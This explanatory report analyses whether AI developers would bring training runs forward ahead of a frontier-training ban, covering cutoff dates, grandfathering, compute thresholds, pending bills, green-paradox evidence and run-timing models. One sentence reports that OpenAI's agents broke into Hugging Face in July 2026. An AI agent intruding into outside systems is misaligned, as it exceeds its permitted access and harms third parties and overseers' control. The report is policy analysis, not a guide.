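# Rushes to Train Frontier AI Models Before a Ban Takes Effect

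## What a ban's dates decide

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Some legislators and campaign groups want governments to ban the training of more capable models, either permanently or until safety rules exist. Such a ban would usually take effect some time after developers first hear of it. If the law also exempts models made before a certain date, which is known as grandfathering, developers have a reason to train as much as they can in the meantime. Doing something earlier than planned because a rule is coming is called pull-forward.

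No country has banned the training of frontier models, so a rush ahead of such a ban remains a prediction. It is based on the incentives that a delayed ban creates and on what buyers, manufacturers and governments did before other bans took effect. The strength of the incentive depends largely on the dates in the law and on how the law defines "training".

### How developers make a frontier model

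Building a frontier model starts with a neural network whose parameters, many billions of adjustable numbers, are set to random values. In the training run, thousands of specialised chips pass text through the network. At each step the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software measures the error and slightly adjusts every parameter to make the right token more likely next time. The run covers trillions of tokens and usually takes weeks or months. It produces a file of parameters with which the network can continue almost any text competently but follows instructions poorly.

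Post-training makes the model useful. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, then have it attempt tasks such as programming problems and reinforce the attempts that a grader scores highly. Post-training used to take a small share of the total computation, but the share has grown since developers found that long practice on problems with checkable answers improves a model's reasoning. Developers can also post-train the same model again months later, so it can keep improving after the large training run ends.

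Inference is running a trained model to answer requests, without changing its parameters. A ban on training, read literally, does not cover inference, so a model that finished training before the ban took effect could keep earning money for its owner.

A legislator who wants to stop only the largest training runs needs a measure of size. The usual one is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. Engineers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

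training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs roughly 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^25 FLOP. A rule with a FLOP threshold covers only training runs above a set number of FLOP. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, sets its threshold at 10^26. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the European threshold is low enough to include models that are several generations old.

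A compute threshold is useful because a developer can work out before training whether a run will cross it. A rule about capabilities doesn't allow this, since they become apparent only after training. But computation is only a proxy for capability. As methods improve, developers get more capability out of each operation, so a fixed threshold allows increasingly capable models. Drafters also have to decide which computation to count. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning together with the original run, while a draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a separate, lower limit for post-training.

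Setting dates is also complicated because a training run reaches a threshold gradually. Ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second need about 29 days to reach 10^25 operations, so a run can begin before a ban takes effect and cross the threshold afterward.

### Four dates on one timeline

The announcement date is the day developers first learn that a ban is planned. Passage is the day the legislature adopts it. The banned act is unlawful from the effective date. The ban exempts models whose training counts as finished before the cutoff date, called pre-ban models, and covers the rest. The window is the time from the announcement date to the effective date.

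A ban's effective date determines when developers may no longer train the models it covers, and its cutoff date determines which models they may keep and use. Statutes often use the same day for both, so the two are easy to confuse. A legislature can also set them years apart, and it can put the cutoff before the law passes, making the cutoff retroactive.

An invented case shows how much turns on each. Suppose a government announces on 1 March 2030 that it will forbid training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and will also forbid the use of models that come out of such runs, except for pre-ban models. The legislature passes the law on 1 June. It takes effect on 1 December, and the same day is the cutoff. A model counts as pre-ban if its training run has ended by then. Four runs are at stake:

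- Run A ended on 1 February, before anyone had heard of the ban.
- Run B was under way at the announcement and ends on 1 May.
- Run C was on its developer's schedule for 2031. The developer hears the news, starts the run two weeks later, and finishes in five months, on 15 August.
- Run D starts on 1 August, as its developer had always planned, and needs until 15 January 2031.

On this timetable, the law allows runs A, B and C, but run D has to stop on 1 December, when most of its computation is already done. Run C is the one moved earlier because of the ban. The table changes only the dates in the story.

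| Change to the timetable | Window | Models the ban spares |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nine months | A, B, C |
| Effective date and cutoff both move up to passage, 1 June | Three months | A, B |
| Effective date and cutoff both move back to 1 March 2031 | Twelve months | A, B, C, D |
| Cutoff alone moves to the announcement date, 1 March 2030 | Nine months | A |
| Announcement and passage both fall on 1 September 2030 | Three months | A, B |

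With the cutoff on 1 March 2030, training stays lawful until 1 December, so the developer of run C breaks no law by carrying on, but it could not use its model from that date. If it believes the cutoff will survive the legislative process, it has little reason to start. The developer of run B fares worse, because it began in good faith and still loses its model.

Unlike moving the other dates, moving the announcement date has no effect on a model that already exists. It changes how many runs like C happen, because a developer that learns of the ban in September cannot finish a five-month run before December. Passage matters mainly because it changes what developers believe. Until the bill passes, they do not know whether the ban will come or whether the law will keep the dates in the first draft, and they have little reason to hurry if the bill seems unlikely to pass.

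A cutoff also requires choosing which event gives a model its date. In the example, it is the end of the training run. If the law used the start instead, run D would be safe, and a developer could begin as many runs on 30 November as it had chips for. If it used the end of post-training, a developer still refining run B in December could lose it. The EU's AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models without banning them, uses the day a model reaches the market. Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 were given until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer models had to comply from the outset.

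### What current proposals say about dates

The best-known appeals for a halt are vague on timing. Sanders's staff quote two of them in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). One, from 2023, called for laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. This exempted every model up to GPT-4 without a cutoff date. The other, a 2025 statement on superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything), describes the conditions under which a prohibition might end but gives no start date.

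Bills have to be more definite, but they attach their dates to different things. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S.2938 in September 2025. It would forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they comply with federal evaluation requirements, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Secretary of Energy would have up to 90 days after enactment to set up the evaluation programme. Because the prohibition applies to deployment, a developer that rushed to finish training before enactment but had not yet released the model would have to meet the same requirements as one that trained later.

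In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which aims to prevent the development of superintelligence in the UK and beyond. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it. It is a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, attributes both this bill and its American counterpart to the fear that increasingly powerful systems will escape human control.

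That American counterpart, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Its announcement date is not clear-cut, because the bill became public in stages. Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September 2026, before releasing the full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* noted. In his office's press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders promised to "immediately pause" the development of increasingly powerful AI. The accompanying summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency is running and has rules in place. But it gives no effective date and no exemption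 for existing models. A developer reading the summary that day would have known that a pause was planned, but not which models it would cover.

The full bill followed on 23 September and supplied some of the missing details. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. (Sanders had chosen similar timing in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), whose halt on construction would begin on enactment.) After the pause, companies that build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, as Roll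 Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports.

A pause that starts immediately removes the gap between passage and effective date, but developers can still rush to train models once the bill is announced. For this bill, they have been able to do so since early September. An immediate pause also leaves the treatment of older models unsettled. A halt to development does not by itself make it unlawful to run a finished model, and on that reading developers would benefit from having a model ready the day before enactment.

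The bill's other prohibition, by contrast, covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. The text lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece that cites the bill as S.5493, notes that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even internally. Because the ban covers possession, an early training date is no defence. Reason argues that the prohibition would catch models now in use, since the sponsors said in September that today's models can automate research and hack into computers.

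That argument is a persuasive reading of those verbs, and it fits the rest of the scheme. Under the September summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems, tasks that presuppose that such models already exist. The summary also counts as superintelligence any system that someone "can easily" modify to reach that level, so the ban could cover a model because of what it might become with further post-training. Roll Call mentions no exemption for models that developers have already trained. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and much would depend on how strictly the department read the list of traits. Under a narrow reading, a model could exceed 10^25 operations and still display none of the traits, and its owner would have gained by finishing early.

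None of this is close to becoming law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had so far done little to restrain the industry, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design and build better ones. S.5493 lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, and could choose new dates.

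## Why a coming ban can reward early training

A frontier model usually earns most of its money before a rival releases a better one. If a ban stops new training but lets developers keep the models they already have, the owner of the best model on the cutoff date could go on selling it for years without facing a better one.

### What a spared model is worth

Suppose a model earns v dollars a month and rivals normally overtake it after t months, when its income stops. With no ban in prospect, it is worth vt. Now suppose there is a probability p of a ban that forbids new training but spares this model. If the ban comes, no rival overtakes the model, and it earns for T months instead. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives:

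expected value with grandfathering = (1 − p)vt + pvT

If the ban also shuts down existing models, the second term disappears:

expected value without grandfathering ≈ (1 − p)vt

Suppose, hypothetically, that v is $1 billion, t is four months, T is 36 months and p is 0.3. With no ban expected, the model is worth $4 billion. A 30% chance of a ban with grandfathering more than triples that value, to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 36, or $13.6 billion. Without grandfathering, the same chance of a ban cuts the value by 30%, to 0.7 × 4, or $2.8 billion.

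A developer that had planned a run for after the effective date can hurry or wait. If it waits, it will train only if the ban doesn't come, which is worth $2.8 billion in expectation before costs. Training early is worth $13.6 billion if the law allows the finished model to stay in use, so hurrying gains $10.8 billion. If the law would shut the model down anyway, hurrying gains nothing, and waiting avoids paying for a model the developer cannot use.

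Because T is so much longer than t, even an unlikely ban can matter. A $5 billion training run loses money if the model would be worth $4 billion without a ban, but it breaks even once the probability of a grandfathering ban reaches 1 in 32, or about 3%. The exemption doesn't have to be certain either, which matters for bills that leave the treatment of existing models unclear. If a developer thinks the exemption has probability g of surviving into the final law, the last term becomes pgvT, and the prospect of a ban raises the model's value whenever gT is greater than t. With these figures, g only has to be greater than one in nine.

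The calculation omits some factors that would shrink the reward. Money received three years from now is worth less than money today, and a discount rate of 1.5% a month reduces the $13.6 billion to about $11 billion. Training costs would also have to be subtracted, and they would probably rise in a rush as developers bid against each other for chips and electricity.

The formula also ignores income during the window, so it best fits a model that finishes training just before the ban takes effect. If a model finished nine months earlier, its developer would already have earned the usual four months of income and would lose little from a shutdown. The developer would also gain little from grandfathering, because rivals would have overtaken the model by the cutoff. The large reward goes to developers whose models are at the frontier on the cutoff date, which favours big runs that end shortly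 before it.

Rivals will have made the same calculation. If three developers finish equally good models and split the protected income evenly, each model is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 12, or $6.4 billion. That is less than half the original value but still more than $4 billion. Competition also puts developers that hold back at a disadvantage, because they enter the ban with models that others have already overtaken.

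Finally, T depends on who the ban covers. If it covers only American companies, developers elsewhere can keep training and may overtake a pre-ban model within months. If the ban sets a fixed FLOP threshold, better training methods could also let American companies overtake that model while staying under the threshold.

### The green paradox

Economists have studied a similar problem in fossil fuels. Hans-Werner Sinn argued in 2008 that climate policies can increase emissions before they take effect, because owners of coal and oil who expect to sell less in future will sell more now. He called this the green paradox. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf explain in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* (2012) that the extra supply lowers today's price, which encourages people to burn more fuel.

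In the theory, an owner can sell a barrel of oil only once, either today, investing the money, or later. Owners will spread their sales over time only if the price rises at the rate of interest, since otherwise one of those choices would always be better. A law that caps future sales leaves some of the oil they were keeping for later without a buyer, so they offer part of that oil now.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, work through a simple version in which extraction costs nothing. Let S be the stock of oil, δ the interest rate and η the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. Then:

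consumption after n years = δηS × e^(−δηn)

With an interest rate of 3% and an elasticity of 0.59, the world starts by using about 1.8% of the oil stock a year, and consumption declines from there. Norman and Schlenker then impose a cap that cuts consumption by 83% from 2050. Without the cap, consumption would not have fallen that far until 2110, so the cap affects 60 years of sales. Owners move the displaced oil partly to the years before 2050 and partly to the distant future, and the cap now binds until 2122. Those 12 extra years imply that consumption is more than a fifth higher from the start. The calculation illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast, since it assumes no growth in demand, no new discoveries, and wells that start and stop instantly.

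AI training differs from oil in two ways. Using a model doesn't use it up, so a developer who hurries brings forward training rather than sales from a fixed stock. Oil owners also hurry to limit a loss, whereas a developer with a pre-ban model may end up richer because of the ban. Truck operators who buy before a stricter emission standard takes effect are closer to the developer's position, because their trucks stay legal. The owners of old American power stations were also closer to it after 1970, when Congress set sulphur limits for new plants only. According to Di Maria and colleagues, the rules led owners to keep their old boilers running longer, and emissions fell more slowly than policymakers had hoped.

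Research on the green paradox is still useful here, because it measures whether companies act on rules that have not yet begun.

### What happened before climate and pollution rules

Di Maria and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical test, using an American programme against acid rain. President George H. W. Bush's administration proposed a cap on power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions in the summer of 1989, and he signed it into law on 15 November 1990. The first phase, which covered 263 high-emission generating units, did not begin until 1 January 1995. Mine owners therefore knew for more than four years that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell. If the theory was right, coal should have become cheaper in the meantime, and power stations should have burned more of it and switched to dirtier grades.

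Only the price prediction clearly held. Di Maria and colleagues studied records of coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. They found that spot prices, which buyers pay outside long-term contracts, were about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in the three years before. The discount for sulphur also grew by about 40%. They adjusted for coal quality, transport costs and the price of natural gas, but they had no unaffected coal market for comparison, so other causes could explain part of the fall.

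For the amount of coal burned, there was a comparison group of power stations outside the first phase but in the same states. Between 1991 and 1994, the stations due for regulation bought between 3% more and 9% less fuel than the comparison group, after adjusting for earlier differences. None of those yearly gaps was statistically distinguishable from zero. The stations did not switch to dirtier coal either. The coal they bought on the spot market became cleaner, perhaps because some were already preparing to comply.

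Long-term contracts help to explain why cheaper coal had so little effect. They lasted about ten years on average and covered most purchases, so many power stations could not take advantage of a low spot price. But stations that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their fuel purchases by roughly 14 to 17% relative to other stations due for regulation. AI developers probably also differ in how freely they can act on an incentive to hurry, since some control large numbers of chips that they can reassign to training while others must wait for a supplier.

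The acid rain programme was certain to start once Bush had signed it. A ban on frontier training is only a possibility, so the American climate bill of 2009–10 is a closer comparison. The House of Representatives passed the bill, known as Waxman-Markey, in June 2009. The Senate then worked on a similar bill, which would have capped emissions from 2013, until that effort collapsed in April 2010.

*Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) used the bill's collapse to test whether the prospect of a carbon price had been encouraging people to burn coal early. If it had, the collapse should have made coal more worth keeping. The price of coal futures, which are contracts for later delivery at a price fixed now, did rise. An earlier draft (Lemoine 2013) put the increase at $1.30 per short ton. In the published version, Lemoine attributes the rise to storage, because coal became more attractive to hold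 once its future use looked safer. He estimates that the legislative process, though it never produced a law, may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010, a small amount for a country that was emitting more than 5 billion tons a year.

Norman and Schlenker object that the event Lemoine used is hard to date. Senator Lindsey Graham withdrew from the climate talks over a weekend, and the bill's odds on betting markets had started to fall before Monday's trading. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was also happening that week. Norman and Schlenker therefore used many small changes in expectations instead of one large one. A contract on the betting site Intrade paid a dollar if the United States established a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. They used its daily price in cents, which ranged from 0 to 57, as an estimate of the percentage probability.

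Norman and Schlenker compared daily changes in that price with changes in oil futures for delivery 1 to 24 months ahead, allowing for stock market movements. Futures prices fell when the bill became more likely to pass, and going from no chance of passage to certainty would have lowered them by 3.44%. The response was about twice as strong on the 26 days when the betting price moved by at least five cents. Copper and aluminium prices, which follow the economy much as oil prices do, showed no such pattern. This counts against the idea that oil fell because traders expected the bill to slow economic growth. Norman and Schlenker conclude that passage would have raised world oil consumption by 2%, compared with 2 to 4% in an earlier version of their paper.

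The price response looks solid. The increase in consumption is less certain because it is largely inferred from prices. Lemoine has pointed out that oil would also get cheaper if people invested less in machines that burn it, and consumption would then fall. The use of betting markets is another weakness. Lemoine avoided them because so few people traded and because those who did might have been watching other markets. Still, the two designs have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

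### When an expected rule slows things down

Oil production needs wells, and companies drill fewer of them if they expect demand to disappear. Kellogg (2024), in *The End of Oil*, built a model of the world oil market to see whether this drop in drilling would outweigh the green paradox. In his main case, demand for oil declines to zero over 75 years. He simulates the market once with producers who see the decline coming and once with producers who are surprised by it every year. The difference between the two simulations is the effect of anticipation. Producers who see the decline coming extract 4.8% less oil in total, and they cut investment by 2% at the outset, before demand has changed.

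The result depends on how long investments take to pay off. When Kellogg makes them pay off immediately, anticipation increases extraction, but by only 2.3%. To get a large green paradox, of 11%, he also has to assume that every producer discounts future income at 3% a year, far below the 9% he considers realistic for most of them. Sarkis (2026), in *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, also finds no rush, with a permanent climate mandate reducing both extraction and the search for new deposits.

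Barnett (2024), in *A Run on Fossil Fuel?*, finds that fossil fuel producers can either speed up or hold back when they expect a crackdown. In his model, burning fuel warms the climate and so makes a crackdown more likely. Producers speed up if they expect cheap green technology to displace them, but hold back if they expect a costly tax, since producing less postpones it. In his data for 2009 to 2019, oil production rose and the price fell when a transition away from fossil fuels became more likely, which fits the first case.

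A data centre takes years to build and pay for itself, so an expected ban could lead AI companies to cancel some of those they have planned. But a training run on chips that a company already has takes months, and the resulting model can start earning soon afterwards, as in Kellogg's case of immediate payoffs. Grandfathering adds an incentive that Kellogg's producers lack, since the ban raises the income of any company with a finished model, whereas his producers face falling demand whatever they do. Companies would therefore most likely respond to an announced ban with grandfathering by building less new capacity and training more on what they have. A long window before the ban would give the reduced construction more time to have an effect.

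### Whether developers would hurry

Few people in the debate over pausing AI have explicitly argued that a coming ban could reward early training. Arguments against a pause have mostly concerned what would happen during or after it. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among forecasters and people worried about AI risk, describes the fear of a "compute overhang", in which chips keep improving while training stops and companies rush to use them once the pause ends. It also reproduces the AI researcher Nora Belrose's list of ten ways a pause could backfire, which includes illegal laboratories, an exodus of researchers to other countries and loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, but not a rush to train before the pause starts.

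In the 2026 forum post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an opponent of a pause who writes under the name antra argues that any real threat of regulation would immediately scatter untracked chips onto grey and black markets. This argument is about companies or others evading an expected rule, not about leading companies training faster before it takes effect. In informal online discussions, some people do worry that agreeing to a later pause would encourage companies to borrow heavily and push capabilities as far as they could beforehand.

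AI companies may have room to speed up before a ban, although a common objection is that they compete so hard that they are already going as fast as they can. Even a company that uses all its chips chooses how to divide them between training, research and inference, and it could give up some current income to finish a larger model. Companies also don't always train at the maximum pace. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had paused training on the model or models involved. According to *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, he also said that OpenAI might have to "pace the rate of AI development". A company could abandon such restraint if a deadline made every month valuable.

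Preparation is a more serious constraint. In the 2023 debate, most participants thought companies needed more than six months of preliminary work before starting their next big model. If so, a developer with nothing ready could not start a run in time if the window before a ban was short, and developers in a rush would mainly enlarge or speed up runs already close to starting.

Investors might also refuse to pay for a rush. They would have good reason to if the ban covered existing models, because the model in the example would then be worth $2.8 billion instead of $4 billion. Even with grandfathering, they might hesitate to finance a data centre if its main use would become illegal before it had earned back its cost. But they would value a nearly finished model more highly, and would want its owner to have enough money to complete it. The threat of losing funding therefore discourages a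 rush most reliably when the law has no exemption.

Companies might also hold back for political reasons, as the producers in Barnett's model do when they expect a tax. A visible rush could alarm legislators and make the ban more likely or its terms harsher, and employees who worry about safety might refuse to take part. This restraint would be fragile, because each company would suffer only part of the political backlash to its own rush, and the company with the best model might even want a ban that kept its rivals from catching up.

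The remaining possibility is that developers won't believe in the ban, which is probably the main reason not to expect a rush in response to the Sanders–Casar bill for now. But oil prices responded to Waxman-Markey even though the odds of a cap-and-trade law never rose above 57% in the betting market, and in the invented example a probability of about 3% was enough to justify a $5 billion run. Developers may want stronger evidence than traders do, because a training run commits money and chips for months, while a trade can be reversed within minutes. Still, they can't wait for certainty, because if a law takes effect three months after it passes, a developer that needs five months to train a model has to start before the vote.

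## How much training could be brought forward

A developer that learns of a coming ban can reassign people and chips within weeks but can't build a power station before the deadline, so the amount of training it can bring forward depends mainly on how it uses the chips it already has or can rent. Moving nearly all of those chips to research for six months would gain roughly two months of progress. Concentrating them on one last training run could matter more, because the runs that produce released models normally use only a small share of a developer's computing power.

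### What a developer can change in time

AI companies divide their computing power, or compute, between serving customers and doing research. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of about 60 to 40.

AI developers spend most of their research compute budgets on experiments, generating training data, and models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. At two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. Three companies are a small sample, and the Chinese figures have wide error margins, but the share was well under half at all three, even though their research budgets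 ranged from $141 million to $5 billion.

With a deadline approaching, a developer could free up compute for its last lawful training run by rationing service to customers and stopping experiments whose results would come too late for that run. If it raised the run's share of research compute from a normal 10% to 40%, the run would get four times as much, and the rest of research would lose a third of its compute.

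Anthropic already has software that assigns work to different kinds of chips at different cloud providers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, has said the company will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if customers become harder to serve, Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports. But cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to the models, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that developers may be unable to reassign the chips behind those sales to research. Anthropic also earned $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so a large cut in service would make sense only if the protected income from a pre-ban model was worth more than the lost sales.

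A developer can also rent more chips at short notice. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing attributes its $567 million third-quarter operating loss partly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments (Rijo, 2026). That was about half of its compute spending in the quarter, at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts. One of its suppliers is SpaceX, which agreed in May 2026 to provide capacity for $1.25 billion a month and phased it in over May and June. Either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX trains its own Grok models at one of the same sites, so it could take back the chips for its own use within a six-month window.

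Renting chips does not increase the total supply, but frontier developers could try to outbid other users for them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

New buildings and power supplies take longer. xAI built its Colossus data centre in just over four months, but 16 months would normally be impressive for a similar project (Berg and Ho, 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). Power stations above three gigawatts take around five years. In a window of less than a year, nearly all the new capacity would therefore come from sites already under construction, which could still add a lot. Anthropic spent about $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 and has commitments of $69.8 billion falling due over the following 12 months (吕, 2026, *Anthropic更新招股书*). Some of its partners depend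 on outside financing, so part of that capacity could arrive late.

Developers could get around the shortage of buildings by pooling their existing compute. Berg and Ho estimate that putting American AI compute under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. But they were considering a government programme, and rival companies would struggle to negotiate such a merger within months. A much larger run would also need more preparation, including trial runs and experiments at intermediate sizes.

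### Putting more compute into research

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, offers a way to estimate what extra research compute would achieve. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the period between two milestones: AI that automates machine-learning engineering, and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability advances at a rate that depends on how useful current models are for research and on how much compute goes into it:

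pace of progress = research productivity × √(research compute)

Under this rule, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. In the baseline, each of three companies puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Total compute doubles every six months.

At those shares the companies get through the period in 18 months. They would take 69 months under a common rule that set one research share for all of them to maximise their joint payoff. The difference has two causes. A company that speeds up improves its chance of winning a commercial prize at its rivals' expense, so the group gains nothing. It also adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but it counts only its own share of that added risk when deciding how fast to go.

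Gan's numbers are better evidence for the direction of the incentive than for its size. The 18 months and the 50% share are inputs. Gan took the 18 months, along with a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then fitted the strength of competition so that companies would choose a 50% share. The 69 months is a result, but an extreme one, because it has companies cutting capability research to 0.06% of their compute. Such a long delay barely reduces their payoff in the model, which leaves out income from customers along the way and discounts the future by only 0.25% a month. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common share is 7.7% and the period lasts 30 months.

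The square-root rule can be applied to a ban, though Gan doesn't model one. Suppose a developer raises the share of its compute spent on research from 50% to 90% on the announcement date, leaving 5% each for safety and customers. Research compute rises by a factor of 1.8, and the pace of progress by a factor of about 1.34, the square root of 1.8. Six months at that pace produce about as much progress as eight months at the old one, a gain of two months. The gain falls to about 1.7 months if compute is also growing as Gan assumes, because the months the developer skips would have been more productive.

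A developer that starts nearer Anthropic's 60% would gain less, about 22% in pace, or 1.3 months over a six-month window. The result also depends on Gan's assumption, which was not measured, that pace rises with the square root of compute. Over the same window, moving from 50% to 90% would gain almost five months if pace rose in proportion to compute, but about one month if it rose with the fourth root.

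Companies in this model have much more room to slow down than to speed up. Even if all three kept research at 90% throughout, the 18 months would shrink only to about 15. Gan finds that if the prize depends twice as strongly on arriving early, companies raise research to 95%, the most the model allows. A ban with grandfathering would plausibly also push them to raise research, since whoever led on the cutoff date would keep the lead.

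### Timing the last run

Besides speeding up its research, the developer has to decide when to start its last run, and starting immediately isn't always best. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) analyses this choice for a developer with a fixed deadline. Waiting lets the developer use better chips, better methods and a larger budget, but leaves less time to train.

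Let W be the window, S the time the developer waits before starting, and g the rate at which chips, methods and budgets together improve. If the run keeps the chips and methods it started with, then:

size of last run = e^(gS) × (W − S)

The first factor grows as the developer waits and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives the best length for the run:

W − S = 1/g

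The best length for a training run, 1/g, doesn't depend on the deadline. A developer with more than 1/g left before the deadline should wait until exactly 1/g remains, and one with less should start at once.

Using 2022 growth rates, Sevilla and colleagues put the best length for a training run at 6.5 months. Newer rates shorten it to about 4.5 months. Epoch AI estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Its latest figures show spending on compute growing by a factor of four a year at Anthropic and three at OpenAI, so 3.5 is a reasonable middle value. Adding the natural logarithms of 1.35, 3 and 3.5 gives a g of 2.65 a year, and the best length is 1/g. The 4.5-month figure and those in the table are this report's calculations, not Epoch AI's. They measure size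 in effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were additional operations.

| Window | When to start | Length of run | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | At once | 1 month | 0.22 |
| 4.5 months | At once | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 6 months | After 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.4 |
| 12 months | After 7.5 months | 4.5 months | 5.2 |

A new run that fits into one month is thus less than a quarter the size of one that fits into 4.5 months. However, the table covers only runs that start after the announcement. With only a month, a developer already three months into a run would do far better to finish it than to start a new one.

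Most of the growth between the second row and the last would have happened without a ban. The rush adds to it by timing the last run to end exactly on the deadline. If a developer trains one 4.5-month run after another, its newest model is on average a little over two months old. Timing the run to the deadline makes the newest model on that date about 1.65 times larger than it would otherwise have been. If the developer also quadruples the run's share of compute, as in the earlier example, the run becomes six or seven times larger in total. This estimate is generous because it assumes the developer can handle such a jump without further trial runs.

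The estimate of 4.5 months also assumes that growth is smooth and continues after the announcement, that the developer has finished its preparations, and that it cares only about the size of the model it has on the deadline. Epoch AI gives a range of twofold to sixfold for the yearly gain from better methods, which puts the best run length between 5.3 months at the low end and 3.6 months at the high end. At those extremes, a 12-month window allows a run about four or eight times the size of the one possible in 4.5 months, respectively.

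Budgets are a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI now leaves their growth out of its main estimate, reasoning that a developer can add newly bought chips mid-run. That estimate is 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a formula for runs in which developers add chips this way but keep the methods fixed from the start. It gives 10.2 months at the 2022 rates and about 6.4 at the newer ones. If investors stopped raising budgets once a ban was announced, the last run in a 12-month window would be 2.8 times the size of one in a 4.5-month window, instead of 5.2 times.

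Developers may not follow the rule. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”*, a forum post, compared the rule with past training runs and found that their lengths were consistent with every limit except the shortest, the one that includes growing budgets. The post also found no sign that researchers use this reasoning to choose how long a run should last. Developers seldom face a fixed deadline, but a ban would give them one, so the rule might describe a rush better than it describes past runs.

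### Why operations are a poor measure of progress

Counting operations alone would understate what developers can achieve before a ban takes effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A rush could therefore produce the most capable model yet without an unusually large training run, and a regulator watching only for such runs could miss it. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which makes sense if companies find better algorithms by running experiments.

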